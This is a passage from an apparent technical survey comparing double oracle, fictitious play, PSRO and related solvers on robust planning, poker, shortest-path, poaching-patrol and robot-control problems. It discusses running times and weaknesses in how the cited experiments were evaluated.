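| 269 × 226 | 16 | not tried | 39.8 s | 17 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not tried | 41.1 s | 15 |

Double oracle was between 12 and 476 times as fast in every comparison. However, CPLEX ran low on memory on the three middle problems, using a machine with 512 MB, so the ratios of 30 and 12 on the two smallest problems compare the algorithms more fairly. The double oracle times also exclude the overhead of calling CPLEX for the restricted games.

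Early stopping explains little of the difference. *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (McMahan, 2006) gives a tolerance of 0.005 for these runs, which is small compared with the cost of a single step, 1. Both solvers also let the robot randomise, so they solved the same problem.

The number of rounds depended much more on the number of sensor placements than on map size. With 32 placements, double oracle took 15, 14 and 15 rounds on three grids, although the largest had 25 times as many cells as the smallest. The running time rose about 22-fold from the smallest grid to the largest, almost entirely because each path search took longer. McMahan and colleagues report that the robot's oracle used at least 90% of the total time.

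The single oracle algorithm, which lists every sensor placement from the start, was slower than double oracle on all seven problems, most clearly on those with many placements. This is partly because it uses more memory. On the largest grid, storing the costs for 32 placements takes about 236 MB, and double oracle has to store costs only for the placements on its list.

These problems have up to 60,000 cells, while the exact tests by Kleine Buening and colleagues use at most 16 decision processes and five-step episodes. They can be this large mainly because the robot never observes the sensors, so its best response to any distribution is an ordinary shortest path under the average costs. In the minimax-Bayes problems, the agent can learn from the transitions which process it is in, so an exact best response requires a search over histories. Success on the robot's large grids is therefore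 weak evidence of how double oracle would scale when the agent can learn about its environment.

### Fictitious play against double oracle

Both algorithms tested on the robot set the weights on past choices by linear programming, so neither is a form of fictitious play. McMahan later connected the two approaches in DOBA+, an extended double oracle algorithm.

DOBA+ keeps a current strategy for each player, much like the average in fictitious play. In each round, it moves this strategy towards a target between the best response and the equilibrium of the restricted game. A line search chooses the target and the step length, within limits set by a parameter $\varphi$. At $\varphi = 1$, the target must be the best response and the step must be $1/(t+1)$, which is fictitious play with the players taking turns. At $\varphi = 0$, the line search is unrestricted. DOBA+ also merges rarely used strategies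 to keep its lists short.

McMahan compared the methods on poker, not on the robot problem. Poker is a zero-sum game with hidden information, so finding its equilibrium is the same kind of problem, but poker players see and respond to each other's bets. The main test was Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified poker game with one private card per player and two shared cards. After a reduction that preserves the exact solution, each player's strategy is still a vector of 883,741 numbers.

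CPLEX took about seven and a half days and 25 GB of memory to solve this game exactly. The second player has an advantage of $0.64 per game. DOBA+ reached a gap of $0.20 in 130 minutes, and CPLEX took 110 hours to reach the same accuracy, about 51 times as long. The full CPLEX run took about 83 times as long as the DOBA+ run, partly because DOBA+ stopped at a less accurate solution.

Fictitious play did about as well as DOBA+ on this game by one measure, the time needed to prove that the second player has the advantage. DOBA+ took 11 minutes, while fictitious play took 10 minutes when the players took turns and 20 when they moved together. On a reduced version of Texas hold'em, DOBA+ was much faster. Fictitious play narrowed the value of the game to a range of 1.8 cents in two hours, and DOBA+ found a narrower range in under six minutes. McMahan notes that a more direct implementation of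 fictitious play might run two to three times as fast, which would still leave it more than six times slower than DOBA+.

On smaller versions of Rhode Island hold'em, DOBA+ could be ten times as fast as fictitious play, but CPLEX was faster than both on the smallest version, where a strategy has about 10,000 numbers. McMahan concludes that no algorithm is a clear winner even within this family of games. The timed runs of DOBA+ used $\varphi = 0$, which removes the convergence guarantee that comes from moving gradually to fictitious play. The reported gaps are still valid because they come from exact best responses.

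### Shortest paths with uncertain costs

*A double oracle approach to minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (Gilbert and Spanjaard, 2016) provides a broader comparison. An agent has to cross a network in which the cost of each link lies in a known interval. The adversary sets all the costs, and the agent's regret is the cost of its path minus the cost of the shortest path under those costs. This is a very simple decision process, with nodes as states and links as actions, but the adversary can choose from an enormous number of environments.

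Each player's best response takes only one shortest-path search. The agent's oracle uses the average cost of each link under the adversary's distribution. For the adversary, the oracle sets the cost of each link to

$$\underline{c} + t\,(\overline{c} - \underline{c}),$$

where $\underline{c}$ and $\overline{c}$ are the ends of the link's interval and $t$ is the probability that the agent uses it. The oracle finds the shortest path under these costs. The worst environment then gives every link on that path its lowest cost and every other link its highest.

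Gilbert and Spanjaard compared double oracle with a linear program that represents the whole network and with two cutting-plane methods, which add constraints as needed. All four compute the exact minimax regret of a randomised agent. An integer program also found the best single path. The table gives average times in seconds over 100 runs, and each row includes only the faster of the two cutting-plane methods.

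| Network | Double oracle | Linear program | Cutting planes | Integer program, single path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 nodes | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Random, 100 nodes | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.096 |
| Random, 1,000 nodes | 0.15 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 59.9 |
| Layered, 402 nodes | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Layered, 2,002 nodes | 52.7 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 22.8 |
| New York City | 48.7 | 107 | 253 | not reported |
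| San Francisco Bay | 11.6 | 90.6 | 29.4 | not reported |

Double oracle was 47 times as fast as the linear program on random networks with 1,000 nodes, but it took 20 times as long on the largest layered networks. Those have 200 layers of ten nodes, and each node links to every node in the next layer. This gives $10^{200}$ possible paths, all with the same number of links, and many of them can be best responses. In the random networks, about half of all possible links exist, so a few paths with very few links dominate the rest. Double oracle has to consider only those paths, while the linear program has to represent about half a million links.

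The two city maps have more than 260,000 nodes each, and double oracle had the lowest average time on both. On the New York map, its times ranged from 0.14 seconds to more than five and a half minutes, depending on the start and destination, while the linear program took between 13 seconds and just under four minutes. Someone with a strict time limit might therefore prefer the linear program there, even though it takes twice as long on average.

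### What early stopping costs

Gilbert and Spanjaard also stopped double oracle after a fixed number of rounds and recorded the smallest regret any path could achieve against the adversary's latest distribution. The adversary's error is the amount by which this regret falls short of the value of the game.

| Largest layered networks | Time | Regret forced, as a share of the exact value |
|---|---|---|
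| 5 rounds | 0.12 s | 0% |
| 10 rounds | 0.26 s | about 64% |
| 20 rounds | 0.59 s | about 82% |
| Converged | 52.7 s | 100% |

The percentages are approximate because they come from dividing the average ratios that Gilbert and Spanjaard report. But the zero after five rounds is exact, and it occurred in all 100 runs because some path still had no regret against the adversary's distribution. Twenty rounds recovered about four fifths of the value in roughly 1% of the time that full convergence took.

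The remaining fifth took much less computation to obtain on the other networks. On the New York map, 20 rounds were enough to force about 97% of the exact regret, in a sixth of the full running time. On random networks with 1,000 nodes, ten rounds gave the same average result as running to convergence. So double oracle is slow on the layered networks because it needs many rounds to finish, but it reaches an approximate answer quickly.

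So a limit of 20 rounds could be harmless on one network but leave an 18% error on another of similar size. One could detect the difference from the duality gap, because both oracles are exact.

### Comparing a mixture with a single path

On the random networks with 1,000 nodes, the integer program took about 60 seconds, roughly 400 times as long as double oracle, which took 0.15 seconds. But the two methods were solving different problems, since the integer program searches for the best single path and double oracle searches for the best mixture of paths.

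A small example from Gilbert and Spanjaard shows how the answers differ. The agent has to choose between an option that costs between 5 and 10 and one that costs between 7 and 12. The damaging environments set one option to its lowest cost and the other to its highest.

| Regret | Costs 5 and 12 | Costs 10 and 7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Second option | 7 | 0 | 7 |
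| First with probability 0.7, second with 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The best single option has a worst-case regret of 3, and the best mixture has 2.1. Both answers are exact, so the difference of 0.9 comes from randomising, not from solver error. On the random networks with 1,000 nodes, the worst-case regret of the best single path was on average 26% above the value of the randomised game, and at most 97% above it. On the largest layered networks, the average difference was 4%.

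The value of the randomised game is a lower bound on the regret of any single path, so Gilbert and Spanjaard used double oracle inside a branch-and-bound search for the best single path. On three sets of random networks with 10,000 nodes, their search took 0.12, 0.26 and 17.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.0, 3.3 and 51.6 seconds for the better of two earlier branch-and-bound methods. The tighter bound let the search discard most branches early, and it examined only four to seven nodes of the search tree on average. On layered networks, solving the integer program directly was usually faster.

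Dropping the whole-number requirement from the integer program for a single path gives a linear program. Gilbert and Spanjaard prove that its value is exactly that of the game in which the agent may randomise, because a fractional flow through the network corresponds to a mixture of paths.

In Regan and Boutilier's method for uncertain rewards, the agent may randomise, and the integer variables describe the rival policy. The integer program and its relaxation therefore address the same robust problem, so any difference in regret between them is approximation error.

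Regan and Boutilier report that their loop needs relatively few constraints, so the size of the integer subproblem matters most. With four actions, going from 10 states to 100 raises the number of binary variables in the subproblem from 40 to 400, and the number of deterministic rival policies from about a million to about $10^{60}$. Branch and bound usually avoids checking most of these policies, so these counts don't predict the running time.

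In tests, the regret under the reward function chosen by the relaxation was usually close to the true maximum. The relaxation also did as well as a more complicated approximation that alternates between finding a rival policy for a fixed reward function and a reward function for a fixed policy. Still, good average performance doesn't prove that the answer is accurate in any particular case.

Regan and Boutilier also compared their policies with maxmin policies, which they consider too conservative, from the linear program of McMahan and colleagues. This again compares solutions to two different problems, so high regret for a maxmin policy doesn't indicate that its solver failed.

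### When the exact oracle runs out of memory or time

Double oracle is an exact solver if its best responses are exact and it runs until the gap reaches zero. *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games* (Horčík, Torralba and colleagues, 2022) uses it to solve problems whose full linear program would be too large. The agent chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and the adversary raises the cost of some actions. In one set of tasks, a ranger plans a patrol through a park without knowing where a poacher has placed a snare.

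In one example with nine locations, the poacher usually catches an animal in 30% of attempts, but in 70% at one especially attractive location. At equilibrium, the poacher chooses that location with a probability of only 0.131, and each of three others with a probability of about 0.28, because the ranger visits the attractive location often and makes it less rewarding. The ranger chooses randomly among four routes, and the poacher catches an animal about 16% of the time.

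Horčík and colleagues computed the agent's best responses with a planner that guarantees a minimum-cost plan. They tried three search heuristics, which estimate the remaining cost to guide the planner. Each task had a limit of 30 minutes overall and 4 GB of memory for the planner. The totals below add up their results over all five sets of tasks.

| Planner's heuristic | Games solved | Out of memory | Out of time |
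|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern databases | 125 | 63 | 2 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 115 | 68 | 7 |
| Landmark cut | 102 | 0 | 88 |

Every row used the same game solver and the same 190 games. Only the heuristic changed, and it affected both how many games were solved and why the others failed. An unsolved game in this experiment is therefore usually evidence about the planner rather than about the number of rounds double oracle needs.

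With pattern databases, the planner solved the original planning task in 146 of the 190 cases, and double oracle solved 125 of those games. Later rounds can be harder than the first because the action costs become more varied as the adversary mixes more cost functions, and the planner then takes longer to prove that a plan is optimal. Testing an oracle only on the original problem can therefore underestimate how long a full run will take.

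The solved games took an average of 5 to 18 rounds, depending on the type of task, and none took more than 60. In one patrol game with 21 locations, double oracle took 54 rounds to find an equilibrium with 14 plans and 15 cost functions. The lower bound on the ranger's cost stayed low until the adversary had found enough good responses, so stopping early would have left a wide gap between the bounds.

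Double oracle took tens of rounds to solve some games even though their equilibrium contained only one plan. In these games, the ranger could visit every location in a single patrol, but the algorithm still had to find such a route.

### What the separate studies imply together

None of these timed comparisons includes a gradient method, and none runs fictitious play, double oracle and a mixed-integer solver on the same robust learning problem. The fictitious play timings come only from poker. The only direct timings of double oracle against an integer program come from shortest-path problems, where the integer program searched for a single path.

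The speed ratios can't be combined to fill these gaps, because they change with the problem. Double oracle was 47 times as fast as the linear program on one kind of network but took 20 times as long on another, although the objective and both oracles were the same. We therefore can't use a ratio from poker to predict how fictitious play would perform on either network, or how a gradient method would compare.

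The studies show that double oracle's running time depends on the number of rounds and the time each best response takes. Exact path searches are fast enough to make dozens of rounds practical. If each best response instead required an hour of reinforcement learning, the 54 rounds of the patrol game would take 108 hours with the two players training one after the other. The linear program avoids these repeated best-response computations, but it needs an explicit model that fits in memory.

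Gilbert and Spanjaard's networks would suit a direct comparison of all four methods. The linear program finds the exact value of even the largest layered networks in under three seconds on average. Fictitious play could use the same two shortest-path oracles as double oracle, and a gradient method could adjust the probability of taking each link. An integer program could also find the best single path, and its result would be reported separately.

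## Experiments where the exact answer is unknown

When policies are neural networks, researchers usually can't compute the value of the game, so they can't measure how far from that value the solver stopped. Most instead report how well the trained agent does in difficult tests. This score concerns only the agent's part of the duality gap, and it depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for difficult tests.

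### Patrols against uncertain poachers

Xu and colleagues presented MIRROR in 2021 as the first method to compute minimax regret policies with reinforcement learning. Their simulator, based on poaching records from a national park in Uganda, divides the area around a patrol post into 25 to 100 squares of one square kilometre. At each step, rangers split limited patrol effort among the squares and poachers decide where to set snares. The agent's return is the amount of wildlife left at the end. The adversary sets how attractive each square is to poachers, within a given interval, so it controls up to 100 numbers.

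Patrols deter poachers from returning to a square and push some into neighbouring squares. Xu and colleagues estimated both effects from seven years of records. The simulator's default deterrence coefficient is $-5$, at least 16 times as large in magnitude as any of their estimates, although the simulator and the estimates may use different scales for patrol effort.

MIRROR is a form of PSRO. Its agent oracle trains a patrol policy with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. The adversary's oracle has to jointly find damaging attractiveness values and the best policy for them. Retraining the policy to convergence after every small change in the values would take too long, so the oracle alternates between updating the policy, updating the values and updating both at once.

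Xu and colleagues noticed that a policy trained for one set of values sometimes did worse on that set than a policy trained for another. In those cases the oracle had missed the best response, so any regret computed from its policy would be too small. MIRROR therefore makes slightly perturbed versions of each new set of values, trains a policy for each version, and adds all of them to the lists. In the running example, if P2 is the only known policy, its regret in E1 appears to be 0. If training on a perturbed version of E1 produces P1, the computed regret of P2 in E1 rises to its true value of 6.

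Xu and colleagues argue that adding policies never takes the method further from a solution. This holds if the run continues until neither oracle can improve, but not if it stops early. MIRROR stops after at most ten rounds to save time. For example, suppose the objective is return and the lists contain P2, E1 and E3. The agent plays P2, which guarantees 4 in the full game. If P1 joins the list, the restricted equilibrium can switch to P1, whose guarantee in the full game is 0 because of E2.

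MIRROR had the lowest measured maximum regret in every setting, averaged over 30 trials, and its advantage grew with episode length. The alternatives were a random policy, a policy trained for the middle of each interval, and two versions of robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains an agent and an adversary against each other. One RARL adversary minimised return and the other maximised regret.

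However, the test covered only attractiveness values already on the lists, and it measured each policy's regret against the best listed policy. MIRROR's policy list also included the alternatives it was compared with. The equilibrium of a restricted game minimizes maximum regret on the listed environments over all mixtures of listed policies. If the test used the same table as the solver, MIRROR had to match or beat every alternative even if its oracles were weak, apart from sampling error and policies added in the last round. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how the policies perform on attractiveness values that the oracle never found.

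### Adversaries that choose impossible tasks

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where the adversary can choose environments in which no policy succeeds. An environment is feasible if some policy can achieve a return of at least $\lambda$. In the paper's modified game, FARR, the agent receives a large bonus whenever the adversary chooses an infeasible environment. If the bonus exceeds any return the agent could otherwise get, every infeasible environment is worse for the adversary than every feasible one, so the adversary never chooses an infeasible environment in equilibrium.

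FARR's solution depends on the threshold $\lambda$. Suppose we add to the running example the broken environment in which every policy earns 0. With $\lambda = 5$, FARR removes only the broken environment, so the solution is the same as in the original example. With $\lambda = 6.5$, it also removes E2, where the best possible return is 6. The agent could then play P1 and guarantee 7 in the remaining environments, but it would earn 0 in E2.

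Lanier and colleagues used a small grid world and three simulated robots. In the grid world, the adversary places a hidden goal, and most of the available cells contain lava. The agent loses 1 point for every step before it reaches the goal and 15 points for stepping into lava. For the robots, the adversary sets two parameters of a probability distribution that generates horizontal pushes at every step.

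The experiments used PSRO to solve each game, but the adversary had no best-response oracle. Instead, each PSRO round added three random environments and trained a separate policy in each one to estimate whether that environment was feasible. The solver then ran 2,000 rounds of fictitious play to find the equilibrium of the restricted game.

Without the feasibility bonus, the adversary put its weight on the hardest settings for all three robots, well beyond those that counted as feasible. In the grid world it always placed the goal in lava, and the agent learned to jump straight into the lava because it would have lost more points searching for the goal. This behaviour follows from the plain maxmin objective when the set includes impossible tasks, not from a solver error.

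FARR's adversary mixed settings at the edge of the feasible region with settings well inside it. A worst-case distribution may need these easier settings to keep the agent from specialising. In the running example, the worst-case distribution puts half its weight on E1, even though E1 allows the highest return of the three environments.

The score was the agent's lowest average return in any feasible setting. For the robots, Lanier and colleagues checked a grid of 121 settings and used seven training runs in each to decide which were feasible. FARR generally had the best worst-case return, although training on uniformly random settings or minimising regret also worked well at some thresholds. FARR, plain maxmin and regret all used PSRO, so their scores compare the objectives and are not evidence that FARR came closer to the equilibrium of its own game.

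In one experiment that did compare solvers, Lanier and colleagues replaced PSRO in the grid world with self-play, in which the agent, the adversary and the policy that estimates feasibility train together continuously. Under both FARR and regret, self-play cycled between nearly deterministic strategies, and the worst average return over feasible goals never rose above $-9$. At equilibrium, the adversary must mix many goals, which PSRO can do by drawing from its list. The agents in the two methods also used different learning algorithms, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

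Random search can work when the adversary has only two parameters. Even then, 50 rounds of three draws each would miss a damaging region covering 1% of the settings about 22% of the time. With many parameters, such a region could be much smaller. FARR can also wrongly treat a feasible setting as impossible if training fails to find a good policy for it, and the agent then no longer prepares for that setting. The robot test could wrongly exclude the same settings because it used the same training procedure to decide which ones to include.

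### Disturbances linked over time

In 2023, Liang and colleagues applied PSRO to an adversary that acts throughout the episode. Their method, GRAD, lets the adversary disturb a robot's observations, actions or both. Each disturbance has a maximum size $\epsilon$, and the change from one step to the next is usually at most $\epsilon/5$. Similarly, a strong gust of wind from one side rarely reverses a moment later.

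Liang and colleagues trained GRAD for 10 million steps on three simulated robots and 20 million on two harder ones, Ant and Humanoid. The convergence proof assumes a finite set of actions, but these robots have continuous actions. The team compared methods by the return each finished agent earned against the newly trained adversaries described earlier, rather than by the size of the gap.

Under linked disturbances to observations, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than that of the strongest alternative. On Humanoid, its lead under disturbances to actions was 17% with ordinary attacks and 40% with linked ones. Liang and colleagues also tried a variant in which the limit applies to the average disturbance over the past ten steps:

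| Robot | PA-ATLA | WocaR | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

PA-ATLA alternates between training an agent and training an adversary, while WocaR trains an agent for the worst case without an explicit adversary. GRAD's lead over the better of the two ranges from 5% on HalfCheetah to 36% on Humanoid. Some of this lead may come from extra training. The alternating methods trained for 2 million steps on some robots and 10 million on others, so GRAD may have had two to five times as many steps.

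Another result shows that the test adversaries did not find the worst case. Ordinary attacks face only the limit on size, so every linked attack is also a permitted ordinary attack, and relaxing the limit on changes cannot make the exact worst case less damaging. But when Liang and colleagues relaxed it in attacks on a WocaR agent, the agent's return went up. They explain that the limit narrows the search and makes strong attacks easier to find. If so, adversaries trained without the limit missed stronger attacks, and the agent's score against ordinary attacks was too high. The lowest return measured under any permitted attack would be a better estimate of the agent's guarantee.

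Later variants of PSRO, such as Global PSRO, choose more carefully which responses to add, but that doesn't help if training never finds the strong attacks.

### When the adversary's response has a formula

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) follows on from MIRROR, but its neural network models the poachers rather than the patrol policy. It is a diffusion model, which generates samples by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The diffusion model learns a distribution $p(z)$ over the amount of poaching in a network of 20 locations. Its predictions on the real data were slightly more accurate than those of older models, with a mean squared error of 23.46, against 24.21 for a Gaussian process and 24.40 for linear regression. The rangers choose a single allocation of effort, so they do not need a policy that responds to events.

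The adversary can replace $p$ with any distribution whose KL divergence from $p$, a measure of how different two distributions are, is at most $\rho$. Let $U(z)$ be the average return of the rangers' current mixture when the poaching pattern is $z$. The worst permitted distribution then has a simple form:

$$\tau(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{-\gamma U(z)}.$$

The number $\gamma$ depends on $\rho$ and on the rangers' mixture. If $p$ is uniform over E1, E2 and E3, the agent plays P2, and $\gamma = 0.5$, then the adversary's weights become about $(0.63, 0.23, 0.14)$ and the agent's average return falls from 5.67 to 4.88.

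The solver, DiffOracle, is a double oracle algorithm whose adversary list contains whole distributions like this one. The formula gives only relative weights, so the solver must draw samples to estimate returns. It uses twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which steers samples towards patterns that are bad for the rangers and reweights them to correct for the steering. If extra patrol effort has diminishing returns, as the theory assumes, the rangers' problem is concave and standard optimisers can find the best allocation.

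With these assumptions, the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds and, with a chosen probability, returns an approximate equilibrium. The stopping test accepts a measured gap slightly below zero, because sampling error can make it negative. The proof requires more samples in later rounds, at least 300 times as many in round 10 as in round 1. In the experiments, the solver instead used 500 samples in every round and stopped after a fixed maximum number of rounds.

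The experiments also used a $\gamma$ chosen by its performance on validation data, while the theorem fixes $\rho$. These problems differ because a constant $\gamma$ lets the adversary move further from the learned model against some strategies than others. In the example above, $\gamma = 0.5$ gives a KL divergence of 0.19 when the agent plays P2 but 0.93 when it plays P1. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't directly apply to the experiments.

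The experiments measured regret against the best patrol for the actual poaching behaviour in each test case. Across synthetic and real data with two patrol budgets, DiffOracle's average regret was 62% to 74% lower than that of a method that assumed the learned model was correct. Its highest regret in the test set was 59% to 79% lower. The real data provided only 31 test cases, which may not include the worst distribution the adversary could choose.

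DiffOracle also beat a method that alternates between improving the patrol and sampling the worst distribution for it. That method combined five runs with equal probability, and its results varied more. Both methods used the same sampler, so the comparison supports solving a restricted game over stored strategies instead of responding only to the latest one. Errors in computing the adversary can also affect the quality of the patrol. When the experimenters changed only DiffOracle's sampler, the accurate sampler gave significantly lower regret than the strongest alternative in five of eight comparisons.

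Uncertainty about rewards can also have a worst case with a formula. This matters for reward hacking, in which an agent raises a measured proxy reward while the true reward falls. Suppose a designer trusts a reference policy and knows only that the true reward has a correlation $c$ with the proxy over the situations and actions which that policy visits. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 there. If a new policy has an average proxy reward $a$, its lowest possible average true reward is

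$$c\,a - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - a^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the new policy's visits and those of the reference policy. The adversary can't change the part of the true reward that follows the proxy. It can choose the remaining part freely, and makes it lowest where the new policy goes unusually often for reasons the proxy doesn't explain.

Suppose $c = 0.6$ and two policies raise the proxy to $a = 2$. One has $\chi^2 = 5$, so its lowest true reward is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, and it is better than the reference for every permitted reward. The other has $\chi^2 = 13$, so its lowest true reward is $1.2 - 2.4 = -1.2$, and it may be much worse than the reference.

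The formula always includes the worst reward, which a learned adversary might miss, leading to a false guarantee. It also gives the agent a reliable gradient, because wherever the worst reward is unique, the gradient of the worst-case return equals the gradient with that reward held fixed. For a neural network policy, however, $\chi^2$ must still be estimated from samples, and an underestimate makes the guarantee too high. Gradient steps may also stop at a poor stationary point, and the worst reward for one policy need not be the adversary's equilibrium strategy.

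### Fictitious play with diffusion policies

Karthikeyan and Pant use diffusion models for the players' own policies in DiffFP, a version of fictitious play. A diffusion policy can represent distinct choices, such as passing a rival on the left or on the right, whereas many reinforcement learning policies concentrate on a single action and add noise around it. The adversary in these experiments is another agent, such as a rival car, that acts throughout the episode. The algorithm reproduces each player's average strategy by drawing from that player's stored policies.

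Karthikeyan and Pant judged convergence by exploitability, which appears to rely on learned best responses. In the racing task, they averaged it over ten episodes per round. DiffFP reached the lowest values, but fictitious play with two standard learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC, also seemed to converge, even though the resulting cars drove poorly. The TD3 cars often went round in small loops without progressing along the track, and the SAC cars often left the track.

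The players' rewards in this race depend on the distance between the cars, so a rival that followed the track should easily beat a car driving in loops. The true exploitability of the TD3 strategy must therefore be large. The measured value was probably low because the best responses came from the same kind of learner, which couldn't exploit this weakness without being able to make progress along the track.

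The DiffFP car closed the gap or overtook in 12 of 20 direct trials that it started from behind. A car trained with QSM, another diffusion method, did so 3 times. Against several unfamiliar opponents, the DiffFP car crashed in 4 of 20 trials and the QSM car in 11. Karthikeyan and Pant claim success rates up to 30 times higher than other methods, but the largest ratio in their published tables of direct trials is about 4.

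Another experiment used a game in which a team tries to reach a hidden target while misleading an adversary. DiffFP's team won 79 of 100 games against an adversary trained with SAC, lost 10 and drew 11. A second adversary came from population-based training, a 2023 method from Czempin and Gleave that uses a group of adversaries to keep the agent from specialising. This adversary did 90% better against DiffFP than the SAC adversary. If that figure refers to wins, DiffFP would have lost about 19 games in 100.

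With a fixed training budget, training against a group leaves less training for each member. Karthikeyan and Pant point to earlier evidence that the benefits diminish as the group grows. The way an agent's results are combined also matters, because an average over the group can hide differences in guarantees. In the running example, P1, P2 and the robust mixture have guarantees of 0, 4 and 5, but all three have an average return of 5.67 against E1, E2 and E3 in equal proportions.

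### Gradient methods for environment design

Monette and colleagues use their gradient method to train an agent on Minigrid mazes, XLand-MiniGrid tasks with varying rules and goals, and the survival game Craftax. Before each training update, the algorithm scores the agent on every stored level and moves the adversary's probabilities towards levels with high scores.

The version that scored better than earlier methods on two of the three benchmarks differs from the algorithm with the convergence proof, as described earlier. Monette and colleagues explain that some of the choices their analysis required made the results worse. The better scores therefore came partly from dropping conditions that the proof requires.

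Monette and colleagues also extended the learnability score, which earlier work had defined only for tasks that end in success or failure. If the agent succeeds at such a task with probability $p$, learnability is $p(1-p)$, the variance of the outcome. The extended score is the variance of returns, which also works when returns can take many values, provided the environment is deterministic.

On a solvable level that the agent fails 90% of the time, learnability is 0.09 and regret is 0.9. On a level it fails half the time, learnability is 0.25 and regret is 0.5. An adversary that uses learnability gives more weight to the second level, so its distribution does not estimate the worst case for regret.

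### Do better scores mean a better solution?

If a test always finds the agent's true worst environment, a higher score means the agent is closer to the equilibrium value. A weaker test can give a less robust agent the higher score. In the running example, if the test leaves out E2, P1 scores 7 and the exact robust mixture scores only 5.

Testing every agent against the adversaries from all competing solvers makes such errors less likely. Karthikeyan and Pant come closest to this with a game of tag in which one agent tries to evade three pursuers. The table gives the evader's wins in 100 games. A dash means they give no result for that pairing.

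| Evader | DiffFP pursuers | SAC pursuers | TD3 pursuers | QSM pursuers | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffFP | – | 81 | 89 | 64 | 78 | 64 |
| QSM | 68 | 66 | – | – | 67 | 66 |
| SAC | 75 | – | – | 42 | 58.5 | 42 |
| TD3 | 66 | – | – | – | 66 | 66 |

DiffFP has the highest average, but its lowest result is no better than QSM's or TD3's. Differences of two wins in 100 games are well within sampling error. The averages are also hard to compare because some pairings are missing. Only DiffFP's evader faced the TD3 pursuers, and it did best against them. TD3's lowest result comes from a single opponent, so a stronger pursuer might lower it.

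Even a perfect test of the agents would not measure the adversary's error. In the running example, the robust mixture guarantees 5 even if its solver returned E3 alone as the adversary's distribution, and a new agent could earn 7 against that distribution. Researchers would have to train new agents on the distribution to find this error, as in the reporting procedure above.
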